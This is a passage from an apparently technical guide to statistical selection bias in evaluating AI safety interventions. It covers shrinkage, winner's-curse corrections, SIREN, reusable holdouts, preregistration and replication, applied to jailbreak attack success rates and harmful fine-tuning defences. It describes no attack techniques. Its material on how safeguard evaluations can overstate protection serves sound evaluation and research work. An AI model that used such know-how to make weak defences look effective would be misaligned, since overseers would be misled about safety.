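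shrunk estimate = b × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where b is the reported effect, s is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. The multiplier is 25 / (25 + 39.7), or about 0.39, so the 15-point fall shrinks to 5.8 points. Other priors give very different answers. The last row of the table uses a prior centred on 5 points, which moves the estimate towards 5 instead of zero.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Shrunk estimate | 95% interval |
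|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | −2.4 to 5.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.8 | −1.9 to 13.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10.7 | 0.3 to 21.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 13.6 | 1.9 to 25.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 1.2 to 16.5 |

One study can't show which of these priors is right. A reader with no good basis for choosing can repeat the calculation with several priors and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that shrinkage removes the winner's curse if the prior is correct. As the selection threshold rises, the raw estimate becomes more biased, while the bias of the shrunk estimate disappears. They also prove that when a study's power is below 50%, the usual 95% interval around a significant result contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the running example, it does so about 78% of the time.

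Shrinkage makes the average estimate too low when all the studies are included. With the prior of 5 points, the shrunk estimates average about 6 points among the significant falls, close to the true 5, but only 1.9 points across all studies. The raw estimates average exactly 5 across all studies, so someone combining a complete set should start from those.

### Learning the prior from many interventions

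A team that has tested many similar interventions can estimate the prior from its own results. The estimates differ partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise, so

variance of the estimates = τ² + s²

Suppose 20 interventions each have a standard error of 6.3 points, and their estimated effects have a standard deviation of 8 points. Then τ² is 64 − 39.7, which makes τ about 4.9 points. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to almost 10 points. With 200 interventions and the same spread, the interval would run from 3.7 to 6.2 points, and the 15-point estimate would shrink to between about 4 and 7 points if the average effect is zero.

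Medicine has enough studies to do this well. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took an estimate and a standard error from each of 23,747 randomised trials. They fitted a distribution to the ratios of estimate to standard error and then removed the part due to noise. Their results imply that the median trial had a power of 13%, and that an estimate that just reaches significance is typically 1.7 times too large. If safety interventions resembled medical treatments in this respect, the 15-point fall would shrink to about 10 points. Van Zwet and colleagues concede that many statisticians may refuse to treat a new trial as a random draw from such a broad collection. That objection is stronger for a system prompt, because it has little in common with a drug.

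A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the individual effects together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes one such framework, from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework uses the result of each attempt instead of average scores, and treats the log-odds of success as a sum of terms for factors such as the model, the subject area and the question. The terms at each level come from a shared distribution, whose spread the framework estimates from the data. This produces partial pooling, in which a group's estimate moves a long way towards the average if the group has little data, and hardly at all if it has plenty. In a safety study, the estimate for an intervention tested on 40 prompts would move further than the estimate for one tested on 520.

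Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But researchers have to choose priors for the remaining unknowns and check that the fitting procedure has converged. The accompanying software, also called *HiBayES*, reads logs from Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations.

A Bayesian analysis needs no extra correction for selecting the best-performing intervention, because knowing which one won adds nothing to the data already in the model. But this holds only if the prior has roughly the same shape as the distribution of true effects. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested a normal prior estimated from data on how well children from poorer families do in different American neighbourhoods. In simulations based on these data, the resulting intervals contained the true value as little as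 1% of the time in some areas and more than 80% in others. They did worst where the true effects were furthest from a normal distribution. The effects of safety interventions could easily be far from normal too, with many interventions doing almost nothing and a few blocking nearly every attack. A normal prior would then shrink the few large effects too much.

The hierarchical model must also be fitted to the non-significant results. In the running example, the significant reductions in attack success average 15.5 points and have a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, which is less than the standard error of each one. A model fitted to these results alone would therefore estimate that every intervention lowers attack success by about 15.5 points.

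### Conditioning on the threshold

A conditional estimate uses the selection rule instead of a prior. If authors publish only significant falls, the published estimates follow a normal distribution with everything below the significance threshold cut off. For a published fall of 15 points, the corrected estimate is the true effect at which half of all published estimates would be above 15. In the running example, where the threshold is 12.4 points, the corrected estimate is 6.4 points. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true effect at which only 2.5% of published estimates would be 15 points or more, and the upper end is the true effect at which only 2.5% would be 15 points or less.

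| Reported fall | What the authors would have published | Corrected fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Any result | 15 | 3 to 27 |
| 15 points | Any significant difference | 6.5 | −3 to 26 |
| 15 points | Only significant falls | 6.4 | −41 to 26 |
| 30 points | Only significant falls | 30 | 17 to 42 |

The lower limit of −41 means that the intervention might, implausibly, have raised the attack success rate by 41 points. A very harmful intervention would need extraordinary luck to pass the threshold, and would then pass it only narrowly. A 15-point fall is fairly close to the threshold, so the interval can't exclude such an intervention. The interval is valid but nearly useless. It would be much narrower if significant rises would also have been published, but readers usually don't know whether they would have been. The correction hardly changes a reported fall of 30 points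 with the same standard error.

### Inference on the best of several candidates

Andrews and colleagues apply the same idea to the estimate for the best of several options. The winner's estimate had to exceed the runner-up's, so the runner-up's estimate replaces the significance threshold.

In the earlier example, ten system prompts were each tested on their own set of 100 harmful prompts, with a standard error of 4 points, and the winner had a measured attack success rate of 14%. The winner's corrected rate is about 15% if the runner-up's measured rate is 18%, and about 24% if the runner-up's is 15%. The corrected estimate is too high as often as it is too low, but here a 3-point change in the runner-up's score moves it by 9 points.

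A simpler method, projection, widens the interval enough to cover all the candidates at once. With ten independent candidates, the interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the winner's estimate, instead of 1.96, so here it runs from about 3% to 25%. This is safe, but wider than necessary when the winner is far ahead. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues starts with an even wider projection interval, at the 99.5% level, and does the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside it. The result is never longer than that projection interval.

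They compared the methods in a study of neighbourhoods in the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States, estimating how much higher children's adult incomes were in the apparently best neighbourhoods than in typical ones.

| Method | Average estimate (percentile points) | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

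The conditional method is so much less precise because it gives a stronger guarantee. Its intervals contain the true value 95% of the time even among only the cases where one particular candidate wins. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid method guarantees this rate only on average over all possible winners. A developer who wants reliable claims about whichever system prompt wins needs only the average guarantee, so the hybrid method is the better default. For cases that need the stronger guarantee, *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) extends it to several winners at once, which would suit a team that takes its best three candidates forward.

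These corrections can also show that selection does not explain a disappointing replication. Andrews and colleagues re-examined a trial of job training at 13 American sites. One site had raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500, but when 12 other sites tried to copy its programme, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The conditional and hybrid corrections changed the best site's estimate by no more than $3, because no other site had come close to it, so something else must have differed between the original programme and the copies. The corrections were this small even though, in simulations based on the trial, the best site's estimate was too high at least 85% of the time. The original report had left out the standard errors, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed them, and they found that their conclusion would hold even if the standard errors were up to 1.7 times as large.

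Correcting an estimate is harder when the candidates are nearly tied. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that conditional intervals then become long and vary greatly from one dataset to the next, and that hybrid intervals have the same problem to a lesser degree. A search among rewordings of one system prompt will produce many near ties.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method also needs approximately normal errors and a known or estimable covariance (a measure of how the candidates' errors vary together). The errors aren't approximately normal when attack success rates are close to zero. When candidates share test prompts, estimating the covariance requires every candidate's result on every prompt, including those of the losing candidates. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't cover a search in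 which each new version is based on the scores of earlier ones.

### SIREN

SIREN, the procedure from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, is meant for use after an automated search of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A search program develops candidate prompts on its own set of questions. When it has finished, the team freezes a shortlist.
2. The team takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into two halves.
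3. It scores every candidate on one half and converts the scores into weights, so that better candidates count for more.
4. It scores the candidates on the other half and calculates their average with those weights.
5. It repeats the split several times, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. For the confidence interval, it uses a bootstrap that gives each question a random weight and records how far the estimate moves. This includes the question's influence on the choice of weights as well as on the final scores.

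The bootstrap needs no new model responses and no repeat of the search, which makes it cheap.

The paper tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with 11 open models, two search programs and four search budgets. It compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the winner's own score, checking whether each method matched a reference value and correctly showed whether the search had improved on the model's default prompt.

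| Subject and search program | Winner's score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Winner's score: right direction | SIREN: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

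These results make SIREN look far more accurate than it is, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule, which weights candidates almost equally. Scores run from 0 to 1, and in the main experiments a candidate that scores 0.1 (10 points) higher than another gets only about 1.1 times its weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best candidate should score higher than that even without any luck. When the paper compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. With more than 1,000 evaluation questions, luck added very little to the winner's score, so there was little to correct.

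A team that plans to deploy only its best system prompt would need to weight the top candidate much more heavily, which makes the interval less reliable when candidates nearly tie. In the paper's simulations, coverage fell to 89.8% when all the weight went to the top candidate, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smoother rule.

SIREN's guarantees are also conditional on the completed search and the fixed shortlist. They don't cover what another run of the search would produce, and they no longer hold if the team resumes the search after a disappointing result and reuses the same pool. The guarantees also rely on large samples, and a pool of 100 harmful prompts would leave 50 for choosing and 50 for scoring in each split, far fewer than in the MMLU-Pro experiments.

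### Correcting a whole literature

Readers who have only the published results can try to estimate what is missing. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Without selection, small studies scatter widely and evenly around the average, while large ones cluster close to it. If disappointing small studies are missing, one side of the funnel is empty. A regression line through the points can then estimate the effect that a study with no sampling error would find.

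This method works badly for attack success rates even when every study is available. With 100 separate prompts per arm, a fall from 60% to 30% has a standard error of 6.7 points, while a fall from 60% to 5% has a standard error of 5.4 points. Rates near zero vary less, so larger effects have smaller standard errors. This tilts the funnel even without selection and can hide the tilt that selection would cause.

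A selection model estimates how likely different results are to be published and reweights them to compensate. Suppose that a thousand teams run the study in the running example, and that journals publish all the significant results but only a tenth of the others. The published effects will average about 10 points. Counting each published non-significant result ten times brings the average back to 5. In practice, the model has to estimate the fraction of non-significant results that get published, typically from a sudden drop in the number of results just below the significance threshold. Van Zwet and Cator show a striking drop below the threshold in a plot of more than a million results from medical papers.

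The third method, p-curve, uses only the significant p-values. If an intervention has no effect, 20% of its significant p-values will be below 0.01. In the running example, about 31% of significant falls have p-values below 0.01, compared with about 74% of significant results in studies with 80% power. The method can therefore detect a group of studies with no real effects, but reliably telling 31% from 20% would take roughly 100 significant results. It assumes that each p-value comes from an analysis the researchers would have run whatever the data looked like.

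Safety papers rarely provide what these three methods need.

| Requirement | Usual situation in safety papers |
|---|---|
| A standard error or p-value for each effect | Two success rates and no measure of uncertainty |
| A common scale | Different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts |
| Studies of clearly different sizes (funnel plot) | Sizes set by a few standard collections of prompts |
| Independent studies | Many studies use the same prompts |
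| A sharp publication threshold (selection model) | Authors seldom calculate significance |

Missing standard errors are a general problem. Luettgau and colleagues say that most AI evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty, and Arawjo says that current practice is either to report no uncertainty or to calculate statistics directly from uncorrected judge scores.

Readers can sometimes reconstruct a standard error from the success rates and the number of prompts. In the earlier comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless requests, however, the published totals aren't enough to determine whether the difference was significant, so readers can't tell whether a p-curve should include it. When an intervention involves training, papers usually also omit the variation between runs.

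A correction for the whole safety literature is therefore not yet possible, but a narrower one may be. The automated researchers of Chen and colleagues scored about 150 training methods for each kind of bad behaviour, including the methods that failed, whose scores published papers usually leave out. A hierarchical model could use such records to estimate how much the effects of similar interventions really differ. Later methods built on earlier ones, so the model would have to allow for their similarity.

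### When the evaluation itself relies on a prediction

All the corrections for luck assume that each candidate's estimate was unbiased before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines what happens when it wasn't. The paper studies decisions tailored to individuals, such as which city to send each refugee to. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another city, so researchers train a model to predict it. They then choose the assignments with the best predictions and often use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers on such decisions in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their methods this way.

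Researchers have justified this approach by arguing that their models were accurate and stable, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the models were flexible enough to represent the truth, or that they chose and evaluated assignments on separate halves of the data. Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains can appear even when all four are true. They also simulated refugee placement in a setting where no assignment could do better than chance, and the standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies. Real gains may still exist, and one of the research teams behind those studies has since produced estimates that don't depend on a predictive model.

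Splitting the data fails here because models fitted to the two halves make the same mistakes if their form is too simple or if they use regularisation, a common technique that pulls predictions towards a default value where data are scarce. If the first model overestimates the benefit of sending engineers to one city, the second probably will too, and its estimate will appear to confirm the gain.

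Most tests of safety interventions don't have this problem. Bastani and colleagues exempt comparisons in which everyone gets the same treatment and the number of options is finite, because the average outcome under each option is then an unbiased estimate. This exemption covers a team that runs ten system prompts on harmful requests and reads the responses. A developer would have the problem if it chose a different safeguard for each user and used a model to predict how many attacks each choice would have stopped.

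An automated judge creates a similar risk, because its label is a prediction of what a careful person would decide. Suppose ten system prompts are equally safe, but the judge's errors make their expected attack success rates differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the system prompt with the lowest rate will look about 4.6 points safer than it is, however many new harmful prompts the team tests it on. If the team rescores it with a second judge whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, about 2.3 of those points will remain. To remove the rest, the team needs human labels for a random sample of the selected system prompt's responses.

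## Designing a study that leaves less room for selection

Most papers don't provide the records needed to correct an estimate after selection. A team still planning its study can avoid much of the problem by making its main decisions before it sees results that could influence them.

### The smallest effect worth detecting

The team should start by deciding how small an effect would still matter in practice. For example, a developer might decide that a system prompt is worth its side effects only if it lowers attack success by at least 5 percentage points. The team shouldn't take this number from a promising pilot study, because such a pilot has probably overestimated the effect. In the running example, where the true rates are 30% and 25%, a team whose pilot showed a 10-point fall would plan for about 290 separate prompts per arm. Its power to detect the true 5-point fall would be 27% instead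 of the planned 80%.

For a comparison that uses the same prompts in both arms, Miller gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂ / K) / δ²

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, V₁ and V₂ are the variation between prompts and between responses to the same prompt, and K is the number of responses per prompt in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

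The running example would need about 1,250 prompts per arm if the arms used separate prompts, but about 340 if both arms used the same prompts. The figure of 340 assumes that 11% of prompts change outcome between the arms; if 20% did, the team would need about 620. A pilot or an earlier evaluation can reasonably supply this percentage, though it is a poor source for the effect itself.

If the size of the test set is already fixed, the team can solve the formula for δ instead. With 100 shared prompts, the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power is about 9 points. Miller suggests using this calculation to decide whether an evaluation is worth running. Over-refusal needs a separate calculation, and the harmless prompts can easily outnumber the harmful ones.

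### Dividing the budget

Adding new prompts usually improves precision more than collecting the same number of extra responses to existing prompts. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. One response to each of about 610 questions would achieve the same precision with less than a third of the responses.

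Repeated responses make more sense when new prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write and check them. The most efficient number of responses per prompt is

K = √((V₂ / V₁) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more response in each arm))

The team should draw five responses per prompt in each arm if V₁ and V₂ are equal and a new prompt costs 25 times as much as another pair of responses, but only one if new prompts are free.

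For safety training, researchers must also decide how many training runs to do. The table below shows how many shared prompts the running example needs for 80% power, depending on how much the success rate varies between runs.

| Training runs per arm | Standard deviation between runs of 2 points | Standard deviation of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 2,080 | Impossible |
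| 5 | 680 | Impossible |
| 12 | 430 | 2,080 |
| 20 | 390 | 680 |

"Impossible" means no number of prompts would be enough. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the standard deviation as known, when the team would have to estimate it from a few runs. If the baseline is a fixed published model, half as many runs of the intervention are enough. With only one run per arm, the team can compare the two trained models but not the training methods.

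A pilot can show whether to spend more of the budget on prompts or on responses. The statistical models that NIST applied to 22 large language models break the variance down by source, so a team could use the same approach to find out which of the two contributes more.

### Who keeps the held-out set

Before developing the intervention, the team should set aside test prompts that it won't use for development. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the data into three parts with no overlap: two to five items for informal experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The guidance calls tuning on the final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in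 drawing out a model's full abilities.

These percentages don't suit a small safety study. Applied to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, they would leave 63 to 94 for the final test, but the running example needs about 340. The International Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters. A safety team should work out the size of the final test first, then develop the intervention on whatever is left or on prompts from another source.

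Near-duplicate prompts belong in the same part of the split, because a reworded development prompt isn't a new test. To claim that a defence works against unfamiliar attacks, the team has to hold out whole kinds of attack as well as individual prompts.

Ideally, someone outside the team keeps the held-out set and returns only the results that both sides agreed on in advance. That person should use the set only once, after the team has finalised the intervention, the judge and the analysis. An outside organisation can do this for many developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

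### What happens when a team looks twice

A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use because each result can influence the next version of the intervention. If a team tests ten equally good versions on it and reports the best result, that result has the same selection bias as it would if the team had never held anything out.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this damage in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the team and the held-out data. When the team asks how well a new version does, the program works as follows:

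1. It calculates the result on both the development set and the held-out set.
2. If the two results are close, it returns the development result, so the team learns very little about the held-out set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. The protection comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single item can affect the answers. If no single prompt has much influence, the team can't easily tailor its intervention to the luck of the held-out prompts. In the simplest version of the guarantee, replacing one prompt can multiply the probability of any set of answers by at most e^ε, where

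ε = 2B / (σn)

Here B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out prompts. If B is 10 and σ is 0.02 (2 percentage points), the factor is about 1.1 with 10,000 prompts, which is strong protection, and about 22,000 with 100 prompts, which is no protection.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) says that the number of bad hypotheses a reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of its size. A holdout with a tenth as many prompts can therefore handle only about a hundredth as many bad hypotheses. With a few hundred harmful prompts, it is simpler to use the holdout once and collect new prompts for the next test.

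### Preregistration and registered reports

A team can still change its analysis after opening a held-out set. Preregistration addresses this by creating a dated record of the hypotheses, data and planned analysis before anyone has seen the results, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. However, a team can still leave a preregistered study unpublished if the result is disappointing.

A registered report also deals with publication bias. The researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before collecting data, reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In the running example, this would change the average published fall from 15.5 points to the true 5.

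The best-known evidence that registered reports leave less room for selection comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of ordinary papers but 44% of registered reports. They call reduced publication bias, fewer false positives or both a "plausible factor" in the gap. That caution is appropriate because the registered reports may also have tested riskier hypotheses, and they may have differed in topics and authors from the comparison group, which was a random sample of ordinary papers.

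Matching each registered report with a similar ordinary paper would make the comparison fairer. O'Mahony (2023, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*) set out to build a database of such matches because there was relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended. Even a perfect comparison in psychology wouldn't show how large the gap between the two kinds of paper would be in AI safety.

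### What preregistered studies of language models changed

Researchers have preregistered some studies of language model safety. The records of these studies show that preregistration can help, but also that calling a study "preregistered" can mean very little.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a forecasting method, not a safety intervention. They tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by having it respond to real users' conversations with an earlier model. They registered 20 categories of misbehaviour, a prediction for each, the two weeks in which they would measure the outcomes, and the statistical tests. After the model's release, they improved the method and registered new predictions, they say before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes,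 they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against assuming no change from the previous model | p-value against a forecast from existing difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

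The final analysis doesn't support the first claim, that the method beats assuming no change. It gives a significant result for the second, but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the team's method look worse, so the team is unlikely to have chosen them to get a better result. Outsiders have to trust the team about when it first looked at OpenAI's private data.

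*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark that measures what models leave out of medical answers, also lists its deviations from its plan, which was to give every response in the main study a structured evaluation and to exclude pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main responses received that evaluation, and 540 of the 785 scores in the analysis came from a pilot. Anyone who knew only that the study was preregistered would assume it provided much stronger confirmation than it did.

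The label "preregistered" was even less accurate for *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), which studied groups of simulated agents, some of which had safety instructions. Its abstract describes four preregistered studies, but its methods section says that the first was exploratory. In the second study, Fukui registered the hypotheses 17 minutes before starting the second of two stages. That was early enough for the second-stage data, which didn't exist yet, but the main test pooled both stages, and about 40% of the planned simulations belonged to the first.

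Fukui also registered a correlation above 0.3 across 16 languages as the criterion for one hypothesis, and counted the hypothesis as supported although the p-value was 0.064. If there were no real relationship, a correlation above 0.3 would appear about 13% of the time, so the criterion was lenient even though it was registered in advance.

### Exploring freely before a short test

Much safety research is exploratory, but researchers can still preregister. They can explore until they understand how a model behaves and then write down their hypotheses.

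In the exploratory phase, the team can try any system prompt, change judges, read responses and follow up on surprises, as long as it keeps a log. It then chooses one version and writes a one- or two-page plan stating the intervention, the baseline, the attacks, the judge, the main measure, the limit on side effects and the rule for excluding data. In the confirmatory phase, the team runs that plan once on data it hasn't used.

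Suppose a team tries ten system prompts on the same 100 harmful prompts, and each truly lowers the attack success rate by 5 percentage points. If the errors in the measured effects have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten will appear to lower it by about 8.6 points on average. If the team then tests that system prompt on 340 new harmful prompts, the estimate will average 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.8.

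If the confirmatory test fails, the team can return to exploring, but it should report the failure and will need new data for the next test. The earlier findings are still worth publishing, labeled as exploratory. If the idea is easy to test and nobody plans to deploy it, they may be enough.

### When the next model arrives first

Models change so quickly that a result may be out of date before a journal has reviewed the plan, which is a good reason to avoid registered reports when reviews are slow. Researchers can still post a dated plan on a public registry, which doesn't require review.

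In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a safeguard that relies on frequent model releases. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a rule defining which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released. Because that model didn't exist when they registered the method, they can't have tuned the method to it. In the period studied, the median wait for the next model would have been about ten days.

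Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, or ways of prompting and running a model, on 20 models. They used two tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher wanted to find didn't exist. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. When Thomas and colleagues ran their own preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

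The food-diary result mostly reflects noise. The study counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which happened in 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%). When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the rate on the next model was 27%, so it was hardly more likely than other configurations to produce another. This still supports the protocol, because a new test exposes lucky results whether or not the researcher intended to cheat.

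Testing the next model has drawbacks for safety work, because a developer usually needs to know about the model it is about to release. Safety training would have to be repeated on the new model, and if that model already refuses almost every attack, a useful intervention may show no effect. Thomas and colleagues argue that ordinary preregistration can't protect research on a model that is already available, because researchers can run the analysis before registering it. They can do this only if they have the test data, so having someone else keep the prompts would prevent it.

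### What to report

Official guidance covers some of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the agency's January 2026 draft on these evaluations as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network does more to prevent selection. It asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, check automated judges against human judgements and report uncertainty, and it describes preregistration as best practice. But its guidance is mainly about measuring capabilities and explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. The following checklist adapts these practices to safety interventions.

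| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Variants tried | The number of versions of the intervention, judge and analysis, and how the team chose among them |
| Runs discarded | Every failed, stopped or excluded run, with the reason |
| Seeds | The number of training runs per arm and the result of each |
| Held-out data | The number of prompts and groups of similar prompts, who kept them and how often the team saw results |
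| Judge validation | Sensitivity and false-positive rate in each arm, with the number of human labels |
| Attack budget | The kinds of attack, the attempts per request and whether the attacks adapted to the defence |
| Side effects | Over-refusal and loss of ability, with intervals and the limits set in advance |
| Uncertainty | Both success rates, the counts, an interval for the difference and the sources of error it includes |
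| Changes of plan | Each departure from the registered plan, and whether it came before or after the results |

A team can cover several of these items at once by releasing a file with every variant's result on every prompt, including the variants it dropped. The file can contain the judge's labels without the harmful responses. Readers could then calculate paired standard errors and correct the winning variant's score for selection.

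## Replication and what it has found

Releasing the results on every prompt lets other people check a study, but what they can find depends on which parts they repeat. Reproduction usually means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, and replication means asking the same question with new data, as Karolinska Institutet (2026) explains in its account of a large social science project. A replicator can also test the claim in a new setting.

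| What the replicator repeats | Errors this can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis, on the saved responses | Coding mistakes, wrong scoring, unreported exclusions | Whether the prompts were lucky or the variant selected |
| The study, on new prompts and new training runs | Luck, and any selection that exploited it | Whether the judge or the attack was any good |
| The claim, on other models, attacks or judges | Effects that exist only in the original setting | Whether the original was right about its own setting |

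Rerunning a published analysis often fails to reproduce its results. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. When the teams started from the original researchers' final dataset, 58% of the articles were fully reproducible. When they started from the raw data, only 28% were, because the teams had to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. In a safety evaluation, the model's responses are the raw data and the judge's labels are the final dataset. Someone who has only the labels can check the calculations, but needs the responses to check whether the judge labeled them correctly.

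New data can show that a result was due to chance, but it can't reveal a measurement error that the replicator repeats. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tested this with known faults in how a study ran and scored language models. In six of 16 combinations of a fault and a model, a large distortion reappeared on a second set of questions, so a replication would have confirmed the wrong result. The study's design determined the size of the distortion in five of these six, so the sixth, a scoring fault with a distortion of 14.5 points, is more informative. Four combinations contradicted the prediction, and the remaining six were inconclusive or could not be evaluated.

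If an intervention involves training, a replication also needs new training runs. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced a defence against harmful fine-tuning. According to its appendix, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed, but failed after a single pass at the same learning rate with another. Two replications that differed only in their seed could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The paper used the customary seed of 42 throughout and gave no averages over seeds because the results were so sensitive to the choice of seed.

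### Planning around a published effect

A replicator who chooses the number of prompts based on the published effect will usually choose too few. In the running example, the true fall is 5 points, but the statistically significant falls average 15.5. A replicator who wants 80% power to detect a 15.5-point fall will use about 110 separate prompts per arm. That gives about 13% power to detect the true fall, so about 87 in 100 such replications will appear to fail even though the intervention works.

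Discounting the published effect helps, but the replication may still be too small. If the replicator assumes that the true fall is half the published one, the plan calls for about 500 prompts per arm and has 43% power. As in any new study, it is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter. If that is a 5-point fall, the replication needs about 1,250 separate prompts per arm.

### When two results agree

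Researchers most often count a replication as successful if its result is also statistically significant. By this standard, two teams could repeat the study that reported 15.5 points, both observe a fall of exactly 5 points, and still get different verdicts because only one team's result is significant.

| | 110 prompts per arm | 1,250 prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the fall | −7 to 17 points | 1.5 to 8.5 points |
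| Significant fall? | No (p = 0.40) | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Significantly different from 15.5 points? | No (p = 0.23) | No (p = 0.11) |
| Too small for the original study to detect? | Unclear | Yes |
| Average of both studies, weighted by precision | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |

By the usual criterion, the smaller replication failed and the larger one succeeded. Neither contradicts the original, whose interval of about 3 to 28 points is compatible with almost any result. The fourth row uses the small telescopes criterion, which tests whether the true effect is smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. That threshold is 9.6 points here, and the larger replication rules out an effect that large. The larger replication therefore supports the claim that the intervention works, but also shows that the first study was too small to measure the effect.

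The last row shows the danger of averaging. The original result was selected for being significant, so its exaggeration carries into the average. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) found that combined estimates were close to unbiased if the method corrected for bias in the original study. On real pairs of studies from the social sciences, these estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. The simulations also showed that, at typical sample sizes, the common criteria can't reliably determine whether a replication succeeded. Reporting both estimates, their intervals and the difference between them is more useful than declaring success or failure.

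### What psychology and social science found

The largest of these projects is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports its results for 274 claims from 164 papers. Between 29% and 75% of papers replicated, depending on which of 13 criteria the researchers applied.

In an earlier well-known project, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. In another, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals.

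| Project | Significant in the same direction | Size of effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 36% of studies | About half |
| Camerer and colleagues | 62% of studies | About half |
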